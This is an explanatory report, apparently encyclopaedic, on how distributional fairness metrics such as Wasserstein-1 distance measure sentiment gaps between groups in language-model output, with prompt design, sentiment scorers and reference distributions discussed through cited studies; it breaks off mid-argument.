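# Distributional fairness metrics for sentiment in debiased language models

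## What a sentiment distribution is and why groups are compared by it

A distributional fairness metric for sentiment measures how much the emotional tone of a language model's writing depends on which group of people it is writing about. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It also picks up associations from that text, so it may write more warmly about bakers than about accountants, or about girls than about boys. The metrics compare the whole spread of tone that the model produces for each group, from hostile to glowing. Developers and auditors use them mostly to judge *debiasing*, which is any change meant to reduce differences in how a model treats groups. The change can be to the model's training, its weights (the numbers it has learned), its activations (the numbers it computes while running)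 or its prompts.

### How one prompt yields a distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. Each token drawn affects the probabilities of those that follow, so the same prompt can lead to a cheerful story on one run and a complaint on the next.

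An evaluator measures tone by passing each text to a *scorer*, which may be a classifier, a word list or another language model. The scorer returns a *sentiment score*, here a number from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The *sentiment distribution* is how often each score occurs across many texts, so a single text gives only one draw from it.

The standard example comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They used GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to generate 1,000 continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we", then did the same with "accountant". They scored all the continuations with Google's commercial sentiment classifier. The baker texts were more positive overall, but neither occupation determined the tone. Among the paper's sample continuations, one about a baker ends "This really sucks", while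 one about an accountant describes an income rising to £12,000.

They report a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.13 between the two distributions. This means that turning one distribution into the other with as little movement as possible would shift the scores by 0.13 on average, about an eighth of the scale. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and would be 1 if every text about one occupation scored 1 and every text about the other scored 0.

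The 0.13 gap in GPT-2 is no guide to the size of the gap today, because that model dates from 2019, could only continue the text it was given, and is tiny beside current models. Newer models still show gaps, at least on some tasks. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain unfavourable automated decisions to the people concerned, including students facing remedial classes. When they changed only the students' gender, from girl to boy, the average tone of GPT-4.1's explanations fell from 0.44 to 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1, or by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was one of six sentiment gaps that remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. It is not comparable with the 0.13, because it is a difference between averages, was scored with a word list, and comes from a different kind of text.

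The spread in a sentiment distribution can come from variation in the model's responses to the same prompt or from differences between prompts. With 1,000 continuations of each prompt, the distribution for a single prompt shows how much the model's responses vary. Van den Bulck and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and took one text per person. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) took one answer per prompt, at a temperature of 0.2, over 30 requests for career advice. In designs like these, the spread comes almost entirely from differences between prompts. They require less computation and can detect an average gap, but they would probably miss a model that answers the same person kindly nine times and harshly the tenth.

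### Why groups, and why whole distributions

A *group* is a set of people that a prompt names or implies by a sensitive attribute such as gender, religion, country or occupation. The group may be the people the text is about or the user's own, as when Amiri-Margavi and colleagues open a request with "I am a younger male immigrant professional". *Counterfactual prompts* are identical except for the words that name the group, which isolates the effect of those words. If only "baker" changes to "accountant", and there are enough samples to rule out chance, then the change of word caused the change in tone.

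A model's average tone doesn't show whether it is fair, because a model can write equally negatively about every group. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) prompted three models to take on personalities, such as agreeable or disagreeable and honest or dishonest, and tested whether a kinder personality also made a model fairer. The tone changed a good deal, but only a small minority of 144 comparisons with the models' default behaviour showed a change in the gaps between groups that could be distinguished from sampling noise. An evaluator who looked only at average positivity might have concluded that some of those prompts made the models fairer.

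Sentiment is also worth auditing because unequal treatment can remain in a model's tone even when the model no longer refuses or insults. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues recorded no refusals from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, whichever identity the user claimed, yet Llama's sentiment varied with the identity. Feng and colleagues tried a toxicity classifier, and it flagged almost nothing.

Many studies, including that of Feng and colleagues, compare each group's average score, which is simpler but hides how the scores are distributed. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, imagine one model whose answers score 0 out of 10 half the time and 10 out of 10 the other half, and a second that always scores 5. Their ratings are for bias, but the point also applies to sentiment. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of vicious texts, scored 0, and glowing texts, scored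 1, about one group, and only lukewarm texts, scored 0.5, about another. Both groups average 0.5, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is also 0.5, because turning one distribution into the other moves every score by half the scale. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gives an example beyond hypothetical models, in which two groups have the same mean rating of how offensive a text is, 0.375, but different distributions of ratings.

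Averages can also make groups look more separate than they are. In *From Minds to Models* (2026), the mean sentiment of responses from GPT models ranged from 0.27 in the Middle Eastern condition to 0.60 in the European one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was close to 0.5 in every condition. This is larger than the widest gap between any two means, 0.33, so the distributions overlap widely.

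### Demographic parity at one threshold and at all of them

The practice of comparing distributions comes from earlier work on classifiers used to decide, for instance, who gets a loan. *Demographic parity* requires positive outcomes to be equally frequent in every group. For generated text, the positive outcome is a sentiment score above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, parity holds when the same share of texts scores above it for bakers as for accountants.

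But the result may depend on the threshold chosen. In an invented example, 60% of the texts about group A score 0.6 and the rest score 0.4, while 60% of the texts about group B score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, parity is perfect because 60% of the texts about each group count as positive. At 0.7, 60% of the texts about group B still count as positive, but none of those about group A do.

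Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, therefore asked for parity at every threshold. They called this *strong demographic parity*, and it is equivalent to requiring equal distributions of scores. They also proved that the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the gap in positive rates averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the invented case the distance is 0.30, so the average gap is 30 percentage points, although the group means differ by only 0.06. For the baker and the accountant, the average gap is 13 points.

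### Individual and group fairness

After choosing a distance, one must choose which distributions to compare. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced *individual fairness*, which requires a classifier to treat similar individuals similarly, given an agreed measure of similarity. Huang and colleagues applied this idea to prompts. Two prompts are similar if they share all the words that do not name the group, and the model treats them alike if their sentiment distributions are close. The "individual" is therefore a prompt rather than a person. For *group fairness*, they pool all the texts generated for a group, across every prompt, and compare the pool's sentiment distribution with that of all groups combined.

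Measures of individual and group fairness can give different results. The openings that Huang and colleagues used include "The manager said [name] is a" and "My best friend, [name], is a". A model could praise men and disparage women after the first, and do the exact reverse after the second. Pooled over both openings, sentiment would be the same for men and women and group fairness would be perfect, but each opening alone would show a large gap. Dwork and colleagues raised the same objection to group parity in general, that it can hold while the outcome for an individual is "blatantly unfair".

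In a balanced design, every group gets each opening equally often, so if the groups' sentiment distributions match after every opening, their pooled distributions must match too. The individual test is therefore stricter than the group test, and when a debiasing paper reports only the group score, the model may still fail the individual test.

### Neighbouring questions that need other measurements

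These comparisons concern the sentiment a model expresses *given* a group. The word "bias" also covers a separate question, which is what groups the model produces when the prompt names none. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on the baseline. Women are 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of the resident population. Neither comparison uses sentiment scores. A model could write about male and female executives in exactly the same tone and still hardly ever invent a man.

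The metrics below address the question about sentiment. This report also uses methods and arguments developed for the question about composition where they apply to sentiment, especially in discussing what justifies treating a given distribution as the standard.

The sentiment of text a model writes must also be distinguished from the sentiment it assigns when it classifies other people's text, because a model could pass a test of bias in classification and still write about one nationality more negatively than another. *LangFair* (2025), a Python package for fairness testing, has separate metrics for generated text and classification. The classic study of bias in classification, Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018), ran 8,640 constructed sentences through 219 systems and found that more than 75% of them tended to give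 higher emotional intensity to sentences about one gender or race. Later results are mixed. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), language models used as sentiment classifiers kept their labels when "dress" became "Indian dress", though there were signs of gender stereotyping with some opinions about traffic.

One experiment falls between free writing and the classification of somebody else's text. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four models to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender, showed them news headlines, and had them choose labels such as "happy", "neutral" or "unhappy" for that person's reaction. In 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons, the models chose more negative labels for Black than for White personas. This is good evidence that a group label alters the affect a model expresses,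 but weaker evidence about the tone of the prose it would write.

Evaluations of generated text often use a sentiment classifier as the scorer. If the classifier gives lower scores to sentences containing "Jamal" than to the same sentences containing "Jake", the evaluation will show a gap between continuations that differ only in the name.

### The order of an evaluation

Berrayana and colleagues, who reused the method of Huang and colleagues on five newer models, describe four steps, from writing templates to computing a distance. A full test of a debiasing method takes more:

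1. Choose the groups and write counterfactual prompts.
2. Sample many outputs for each prompt.
3. Score the sentiment of every output.
4. Choose the *reference distribution*, the one with which to compare the model's own: another group's, the pool of all groups, or a target that the model ought to meet.
5. Compute the distance between the distributions.
6. Check calibration, for example whether the scorer's stated confidence matches its accuracy.
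7. Estimate the *noise floor*, the score that the metric gives on average from finite samples alone when there is no true difference.
8. Repeat the measurement on the debiased model, and check that its text is still relevant and fluent.
9. Decide which claims about fairness the score supports.

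## Choosing the prompts and scoring the sentiment of the output

The choice of prompts alone can determine which group a model appears to favour. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 continue two sets of prompts about women and men, then scored all the texts with the same word list. With openings from Wikipedia, the average sentiment for women was 1.25 times the average for men. With short handwritten sentences, at the same temperature and length, the ratio was 0.98, which is almost no gap.

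### Templates with swapped group words

A *template* is a sentence with a slot for the group word, such as "Working as a/an [occupation] is". Huang and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of three attributes and filled them with 29 occupations, 10 countries or 34 first names. The filled templates are counterfactual prompts. With 1,000 continuations for each, the occupations alone required 290,000 texts. Adding a group requires only one more entry in a list.

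But ten openings cover little of what people ask a model to write, and Huang and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "necessarily limited and not comprehensive". They chose their countries by running a long list through the model and keeping those that produced the most positive or most negative text. The ten they kept were Syria, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, Iraq, Denmark, Iceland, Finland, Chile and Italy. This selection suits a test of whether debiasing can close large gaps, but the average distance among these countries probably overstates the gap between two countries picked at random.

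Templates can also distort a result because they name the group more explicitly than people usually do. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found signs of this with six racial groups. Their models did not write anything. They labelled sentences of known sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, while the researchers changed only the words for race. The sentences came from three sets:

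- 3,300 sentences with equal numbers of each label, such as "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage".
- 5,555 short statements about a person, such as "[person] was a pimp".
- 48,840 neutral job descriptions, such as one of a "[race] cartoonist".

The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) eleven models, with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, on ordinary sentiment data. Separately, they prompted six models to label the first set without this extra training. For each group, they computed how often a model labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative, then subtracted the average rate across all groups.

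On the first set, most of the fine-tuned models mislabeled sentences as negative significantly more often when they mentioned White people. All of them were also less likely than average to mislabel such sentences as positive. The result was weaker for the job descriptions. Only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models clearly produced extra negative labels for the White versions, though every model still gave those versions fewer mistaken positive labels. The prompted models showed a similar but noisier pattern in most settings.

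The effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the three sets, the rate of mistaken negative labels differed between the highest and lowest groups by 20.7 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and by 2.0 points for Llama-3-8B, the newest of the fine-tuned models.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the cause is *markedness*, the habit of stating a trait only when it departs from an assumed default, and do not conclude that the models are biased against White people. English text often specifies "a Black president" but calls a White one "a president". "A White president" is therefore an unusual phrase, and a model may misjudge a sentence because its wording is unusual. The models made similar errors on sentences that specified heterosexual or male people, which fits this account.

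The explanation is still a conjecture. Testing it would probably require training a model from scratch on text that marks all groups consistently, which the researchers left to future work. It also doesn't explain why sentences about African Americans often had higher rates of negative labels, since "Black" is not the unmarked default.

If the conjecture is right, a counterfactual gap combines the effects of the group and of an odd phrase. In an invented example, a model's texts have an average sentiment score of 0.60 after "a CEO", 0.52 after "a Black CEO" and 0.52 after "a White CEO". A template test would find no gap between Black and White, even though the texts are less positive about a Black CEO than about a CEO whose race is unstated, as it usually is in ordinary prose. The artefact could also create a gap where none exists. The experiments concerned labels, so they don't establish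 whether markedness distorts generated text in the same way, but many prompts for testing generated text have the same form. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, for instance, had some users introduce themselves as "US-born", which few people do when asking for career advice.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing marked and unmarked versions of the same text, such as "a White CEO" and "a CEO". This comparison is limited because the evaluator must know which group the model treats as the default, and because unmarked text describes a mixture of people. Using first names instead avoids the racial adjective, but names also hint at age and class.

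### Natural openings

Evaluators can instead take openings from text that people wrote for other purposes. The best-known set is *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), which draws on English Wikipedia. Dhamala and colleagues looked for sentences that mention a group, or a person belonging to it, near the start, and kept the first five words plus the name or group term. The resulting 23,679 prompts are six to nine words long, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the", and cover 43 groups in five domains: profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. They argue that handpicked openings can misrepresent how much bias a model shows with more natural ones, and can miss biases that nobody thought to test.

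BOLD's prompts are not counterfactual, so they lack the control that templates provide. One prompt about race begins "As such, the young Bruce Lee grew" and another "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able". If the continuations differ in tone, the cause could be race, the two men's lives or the rest of the sentence. Dhamala and colleagues took all their gender prompts from pages about actors and actresses so that profession would not vary with gender. They also warn against interpreting negative text about fascism as bias. Evaluators can therefore use BOLD to compare pooled groups, but not to test individual fairness, which requires matched prompts. They could replace "Islam" with "Judaism" in some of the openings, but a sentence from a real person's biography seldom works with a different name.

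The prompts are also spread unevenly across groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, compared BOLD with US population figures and found that 63.2% of its race prompts concern White people and 1.3% Hispanic people, against 57.8% and 18.7% of the population. Religion has only 639 prompts for seven groups, and groups with few prompts give noisy distributions. If the evaluator compares each group with a pool of all the texts, the largest group makes up most of the pool and will tend to look closest to it. Giving every group equal weight in the pool avoids this.

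### Open-ended tasks

People now mostly ask models to write whole texts rather than to finish a sentence. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had three models write bedtime stories in eight languages. In each prompt, a parent states a nationality, religion and social class and asks for a story of 300 to 500 words for a six-year-old girl, boy or child. The prompts cover every combination of 27 nationalities, six religions, two classes, three parental roles and three descriptions of the child, which makes 2,916 prompts per language. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, for a total of 349,920 stories.

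This design keeps the counterfactual control of a template and adds a realistic task. It can also reveal differences that don't fit in a short continuation. In Qwen-3-8B's stories, forests and rivers appeared more often when the child was a boy, and kitchens and gardens when the child was a girl.

Children's stories are an awkward choice for measuring sentiment, though, because the prompt asks for "positive values". Most stories would probably score near the top of the scale, leaving little room for a gap to show. Long texts make this worse with some scorers. The word list VADER, for example, adds up the values of the words it recognises and compresses the total into a fixed range, so a long, mildly cheerful text can get almost the maximum score. Evaluators can partly avoid these problems by choosing tasks that don't dictate the tone, such as writing a reference letter or feedback on poor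 work, and by scoring each sentence separately.

Longer answers also vary in length and layout, which can affect the score. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues prescribed a format of recommendations, example phrases, a common mistake and a short plan, in about 120 to 150 words. Average length was between 145 and 156 words for every identity, so length probably didn't cause the differences in tone. But a strict format can suppress the differences being studied, because it leaves the model fewer ways to sound warm or cold.

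Templates are best for testing whether the group word changes the tone, and natural openings or realistic tasks are best for testing whether the change matters in use. A gap that appears with both kinds of prompt is much stronger evidence than a gap that appears with only one. Evaluators also need to keep the test prompts out of the debiased model's training, as Huang and colleagues did, because otherwise the model may improve only on those sentences.

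### Decoding settings and the number of samples

*Decoding settings*, such as temperature and maximum length, control how the software turns the model's probabilities into text. Akyürek and colleagues varied both with GPT-2 and measured toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language. With BOLD prompts and ten new tokens, continuations about women were slightly more toxic than those about men at a temperature of 1.0, and slightly less toxic at 0.6. In another comparison, the ratio of toxicity in continuations about women to that in continuations about men rose from 1.07 at ten new tokens to 1.43 at fifty.

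Sentiment was steadier across the four combinations of temperature and length that Akyürek and colleagues reported for GPT-3. The ratio of women's to men's sentiment under VADER stayed between 1.19 and 1.27 with the Wikipedia openings and between 0.98 and 1.07 with the handwritten ones, so changing the prompts affected the ratio more than changing the settings did. Still, a debiasing method tested at one length may not work at another.

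The safest generation settings are the ones the model's users will have, kept the same for every group and for the model before and after debiasing. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and stopped each continuation at 50 tokens.

How many samples to draw per prompt depends on which kind of fairness the evaluator is testing. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000, Akyürek and colleagues 20 in most experiments, Ouyang and colleagues five, and Amiri-Margavi and colleagues one. With a budget of 30,000 texts, an evaluator could draw 1,000 for each of 30 prompts, which gives a good estimate of each prompt's distribution and suits tests of individual fairness. Drawing ten for each of 3,000 prompts covers far more situations and suits a comparison of pooled groups, but gives a poor estimate of any single prompt's distribution.

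The distribution should include all the samples. Akyürek and colleagues kept only the most toxic of 20 continuations for each prompt and found that the toxicity for Hispanic and Latino Americans was 1.32 times that for European Americans. When they kept the ten most toxic, the ratio fell to 1.05. The worst output is worth reporting when one vicious text would do real damage, but it doesn't describe the whole distribution.

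### Refusals and unusable outputs

Some outputs have no meaningful sentiment score, such as refusals, answers in the wrong language, incomplete answers and empty responses. A scorer will still give a refusal a number, but that number mostly reflects the wording of the apology. Many evaluators therefore drop such outputs, but doing so can hide unequal treatment.

If a model answers all 100 requests about group A but only 60 of 100 about group B, and every answer scores 0.6, an evaluator who drops the refusals will find identical sentiment distributions and a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0. If the evaluator counts each refusal as 0 instead, the distance is 0.24. Dropping refusals can even make the disadvantaged group look favoured if the model refuses exactly the requests that would otherwise have produced harsh text. A debiasing method that makes the model refuse more often could then improve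 the score without making the model's writing any fairer.

A large share of outputs can be unusable, as the stories collected by Ouyang and colleagues show. They define a *valid story rate*, the share of outputs that are in the requested language and are not refusals. They report rates based only on an automatic language check, so a refusal in the right language could still count as valid. The rate was 99.5% in English and 92.4% overall, but 49.3% in Swahili. For Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili it was 31.3%, which leaves about 4,600 of 14,580 stories. That figure seems inconsistent with the researchers' remark that the larger models kept high quality across languages.

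Ouyang and colleagues excluded invalid stories before analysing bias, so their Swahili results describe only the half that were valid. They report the rate of invalid stories by language and model, but not by nationality, religion or the child's gender. If Llama failed more often on stories for one of those groups, comparing the valid stories would not reveal it.

Filling in missing labels also carries risks. When a prompted model gave no recognisable label, Kohankhaki and colleagues assigned one of the three labels at random. This keeps every sentence in the count, but about a third of the random labels will be "negative". If the model fails more often on sentences about one group, the random labels can create a gap between groups or dilute a real one.

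A better approach is to report missing outputs as a separate result. The evaluator sorts them by type and gives the rate of each type for every group, before and after debiasing. The evaluator then computes the distance twice, first on the usable texts alone and then with the missing ones included at the least favourable plausible score. If the conclusion changes, the missing outputs affect the result too much to be ignored.

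Amiri-Margavi and colleagues sorted answers into full refusals, partial refusals and no refusal before looking at tone. They found no refusals, but with only 30 requests per identity, a true refusal rate of nearly 10% could still produce that result by chance. They also retried failed calls to the model up to three times, then logged and excluded those that still failed. The number of exclusions should also be reported by group, in case a safety filter caused some of them.

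### Four kinds of scorer

*Word lists* are the simplest scorers. Huang and colleagues used one that counts positive and negative opinion words and returns the share that are positive, or 0.5 if the text contains neither. VADER also adjusts for context, such as negation, and returns a score from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and halving the result converts the score to a scale from 0 to 1. Dhamala and colleagues classed a text as positive if its VADER score was 0.5 or above and negative if it was −0.5 or below. These thresholds are 0.75 and 0.25 on the converted scale.

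Anyone can inspect a sentiment word list, and it gives the same text the same score every time. But it misses irony and much of the context, and a short text often contains only one or two opinion words. The scores then cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, which can make the distances between distributions larger than they would be with a smoother scorer.

*Fine-tuned classifiers* learn from texts that people have labelled. Huang and colleagues trained one from BERT, an older language model, on a standard set of film-review sentences. It correctly labelled 92.7% of the set's validation sentences, compared with 69.6% for the opinion-word list. A classifier that is accurate on film reviews may be less accurate on career advice or news, and it can learn from its training text to associate certain groups with positive or negative sentiment.

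*Commercial services*, such as Google's sentiment classifier, need no training by the evaluator, but outsiders can't inspect them, and the provider may change them between the tests of the original and debiased models. Huang and colleagues had also used Google's service to label training data for one of their debiasing methods, so an improvement measured only with that service might have meant only that the model had adapted to Google's classifier. They also used two other scorers, which guarded against this problem.

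*Language-model judges* follow written instructions, so they can handle long texts, many languages and questions more specific than overall tone. Their accuracy depends heavily on the model. On the 3,300 race sentences, Kohankhaki and colleagues measured 43% for OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022, and 92% for Qwen-2.5-7B, the lowest and highest results, each with nine worked examples in the prompt. Much stronger judges now exist, but a judge that is right about most texts can still treat groups differently. Judges also need checking on the task they are used for. Ouyang and colleagues used a language model to extract traits and settings from their stories. In a sample of 800, two annotators found that the text clearly or partly supported about 86% of what the model extracted.

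Huang and colleagues compared three scorers with human ratings of 100 generated sentences. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the texts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.79 for the BERT classifier, 0.75 for Google's service and 0.67 for the opinion-word list. With only 100 sentences, the difference between 0.79 and 0.75 is too small to show whether the BERT classifier or Google's service agrees better with human ratings.

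People do not agree perfectly on sentiment either. In the same project, the annotators' agreement was 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so a scorer cannot be expected to match every person's judgement. More importantly, a high correlation over all texts does not show that a scorer is fair. It could correctly rank the sentences about women and, separately, those about men, but score all those about men slightly too low.

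### How a scorer creates a false gap

Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of error with 8,640 sentences that Kiritchenko and Mohammad constructed in 2018. The sentences form minimal pairs that differ only in a name or another word for the person, so both sentences in a pair should get the same score. A RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews scored the female versions about 0.04 higher than the male ones, and sentences with European-American names about 0.03 higher than those with African-American names. Both differences were statistically significant. They came from the classifier, since no language model had written the sentences.

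If a scorer adds 0.04 to the score of every text about one group, two identical distributions will appear to be 0.04 apart in Wasserstein-1 distance. That is nearly a third of the 0.13 distance between bakers and accountants in GPT-2. It also equals the gap that Van den Bulck and colleagues found between explanations for girls and for boys, when both are put on a 0-to-1 scale. A gap of that size therefore needs a check on the scorer before anyone attributes it to the model, though this doesn't refute their finding, because they used a different scorer.

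The scorer's error can also hide a real gap. If a model's texts about women are on average 0.04 less positive than its texts about men, a scorer that rates texts about women 0.04 too high will give both groups the same average. A developer who debiases a model until these averages match will have trained it to write less positively about women than about men.

Word lists have the same problem, because they include some words for groups. Zhang and colleagues compared VADER scores within pairs of sentences that differed mainly in the group they described. In the pairs about social class, the stereotyped sentences scored 0.43 lower on VADER's scale from −1 to 1. They attribute the difference to the word "poor", which VADER counts as negative even when it only describes income. "Elderly" and "disabled" appear to have a similar, smaller effect.

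### Remedies for scorer bias

Group words should be masked before the text is scored. Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ", so any oddity this introduces is the same for every group. They point out that indirect clues remain. For example, a text about "Person" may still contain "she", "actress" or "mosque". Masking should cover only neutral terms, because a slur the model generated is part of the sentiment the evaluator wants to measure.

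**The scored text should not include the prompt.** Otherwise it always contains the group word and any sentiment in the template, such as the "exciting new job" in two of the templates that Huang and colleagues wrote. Akyürek and colleagues scored the prompt and continuation together because scorers handle sentence fragments poorly. This is less of a problem with a chat model, whose answer is usually a complete text. Even without the prompt, the scored text often contains the group word because the model repeats it, so the word should be masked in the continuation too. In the undebiased models that Huang and colleagues trained, between 10% and 54% of continuations repeated the group word, depending on the attribute and the training text.

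It is better to combine a word list, a classifier and a language-model judge than to use similar scorers, because two classifiers trained on the same film reviews may share the same bias. The scorers use the scale differently, so their distances are not directly comparable, but they can be compared on the direction of the gap and on whether debiasing reduced it. Akyürek and colleagues found that VADER put GPT-2's sentiment for women at 1.03 times that for men, while a DistilBERT model put it at 0.94 times. This disagreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they describe the DistilBERT model as trained for sentiment on SQuAD, which is a question-answering dataset, and the model they link to is a question-answering model. Each scorer needs to be checked against human ratings before its disagreement with another can be given much weight.

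To measure the sentiment scorer's own bias, the evaluator takes a few hundred of the model's outputs, swaps the names and group words to make a version of each for every group, and scores all the versions. Any difference between versions of the same text comes from the scorer. The model's own outputs work better than ready-made sentences because the scorer's bias may depend on the kind of text. The evaluator can safely subtract the difference from the final result only if it is about the same for every text. Otherwise, it is better to treat it as a margin of error and draw no conclusion about the model from a gap between groups that is no larger than the scorer's.

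Where the swapped versions make sense, the evaluator can average their scores and use the result as the original text's score. The text then gets the same score whichever group the model wrote it about, which removes the direct effect of the swapped words. Indirect clues can still affect the score, and averaging does not show whether the scorer's confidence is equally reliable for every group (calibration). Even with corrections of this kind, sentiment still measures the tone of the whole text rather than *regard*, the attitude the text expresses towards the group.

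## Choosing the reference distribution

After scoring the outputs, the evaluator has a sentiment distribution for each group and needs a reference distribution to compare it with. The choice of reference can determine whether a model appears biased. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, measured how strongly language models associate professions with men and with women. Llama and Qwen models showed no bias when compared with an even split, but notable bias when compared with the real shares of men and women in each US profession. Evaluators of sentiment face a similar choice, but have no labour statistics to use as a reference.

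### References from the model's own output

The simplest reference for one group is another group's distribution. Huang and colleagues compute the Wasserstein-1 distance between every pair of groups for each template and average the results, so their 29 occupations and ten templates yield 4,060 distances. This approach assumes that the groups' distributions should be alike, but it doesn't assume what the tone should be. Comparing every group with a single one, such as men, also assumes that the model treats that group correctly. Debiasing methods that train a model towards one group's average tone make the same assumption.

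When the reference is the pool of all groups, as in the test of group fairness, it is an average over the groups the evaluator chose, so adding a group changes the reference for the others. Each group is also part of the pool, which brings the pool closer to it. With two equally weighted groups, the distance from either group to the pool is exactly half the distance between the two groups.

Averaging over many groups can hide an outlier. Suppose nine countries have identical sentiment distributions and a tenth country has the same distribution shifted down by 0.20. The tenth country is 0.18 from the pooled distribution and the others are each 0.02 from it, so the average is only 0.036. The largest distance is therefore worth reporting next to the average.

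Using output for a prompt that names no group as the reference can show which group is the exception. If texts about "a baker" match texts about "a person", but texts about "an accountant" are more negative, accountants are the exception. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues used such a reference to study painkiller prescriptions in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025). They removed the patient's ethnicity, gender or age from each medical case, then tested whether putting it back changed the probability that a model would name each drug.

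A prompt that names no group isn't necessarily neutral, because the model may supply one itself. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested made most of their US chief executives women, so the tone after "a CEO" may be mostly the tone for female CEOs. The default group can also change with the language of the prompt. In a separate test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, women made up 68% of the characters after English prompts and 43% after matching Chinese ones. Adding the group word also makes the phrase less usual, a further problem called markedness.

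### Human-written text on the same subjects

The Wikipedia sentences from which BOLD takes its prompts provide a reference from outside the model. For example, the sentence that begins "On February 4, 2009, Debbie Allen was" ends positively on Wikipedia, but a model continued it with negative text. Dhamala and colleagues chose Wikipedia because it covers many subjects and because volunteers from varied backgrounds write and review it. They found that most of the models they tested showed larger biases than the Wikipedia text.

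Maslenkova and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine small models. They trained three architectures (GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) on each of three datasets, HC4 (their own collection of medical and scientific text), SlimPajama and FineWeb (both general web datasets). The models completed BOLD's prompts about race and gender. A classifier then labelled the completions and the original Wikipedia sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers tested whether the share of each label differed between the two sets of text.

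The Wikipedia sentences were themselves uneven:

- 4.4% of the sentences about men were negative, against 2.9% of those about women.
- 12.6% of the sentences about Hispanic and Latino Americans were negative, the highest share of the four ethnic groups.
- 44.3% of the sentences about Asian Americans were positive, again the highest share.
- 60.4% of the sentences about European Americans were neutral, also the highest.

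Most models shifted from neutral towards positive text for both genders, often more for women. The models trained on HC4 showed no statistically significant shift for either gender and were generally more neutral than Wikipedia about ethnic groups, especially European Americans. Models trained on FineWeb tended to be more positive about every ethnic group. For most of the nine models, negative text about Hispanic and Latino Americans was less common than in Wikipedia.

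Maslenkova and colleagues describe this last change as corrective, although if Wikipedia were the standard, a model would have to keep the 12.6%, and writing less negatively would count as an error. So they use Wikipedia only to describe how the models differ from a familiar text, and judge the differences by another idea of what is fair. That is reasonable, but it means the distance from Wikipedia can't serve as the fairness score.

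The 12.6% is also fragile because it probably represents about 13 sentences, as Hispanic and Latino Americans account for only about 100 of BOLD's race prompts. The models had 124 to 179 million weights, far fewer than current models, so the direction of their shifts is weak evidence about current ones. The neutrality of the HC4 models may simply reflect the dry style of scientific writing.

An evaluator who uses human text as the reference therefore assumes that its writers treated the groups properly and that the genre fits the task. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of fairness datasets, warn that BOLD may inherit Wikipedia's social and cultural biases. An encyclopaedia is also a poor guide to how warm a reference letter should be. For that task, the evaluator would need real letters about comparable people and would have to ask whether the letter writers were fair.

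### Should the groups' distributions be equal?

One side of this dispute holds that any difference in tone caused by the group word alone is bias. Counterfactual prompts isolate that effect, and the evaluator does not have to decide how positive the text should be. This view is widespread. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume a fair model would treat groups alike.

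Wang and colleagues argue instead that a fair model must sometimes distinguish between groups, because groups can differ in their legal treatment, history or circumstances. The military draft in the United States, for instance, has applied only to men. The same argument extends to sentiment, since accurate text about two groups with different histories will often differ in tone.

They also found that enforcing equality can make models less accurate. They wrote multiple-choice questions, some of which had a correct answer that distinguished between groups, and gave three large models four different instructions to be unbiased. In nearly every case, the models did worse on those questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, once told to be fair, answer that neither men nor women were. The models date from 2024 and the task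 was not free writing, but a debiasing method that evens out tone could plausibly also make a model less accurate.

Defenders of parity can reply that the comparison should cover only prompts where no relevant fact differs between the groups. Two invented prompts show how far this gets:

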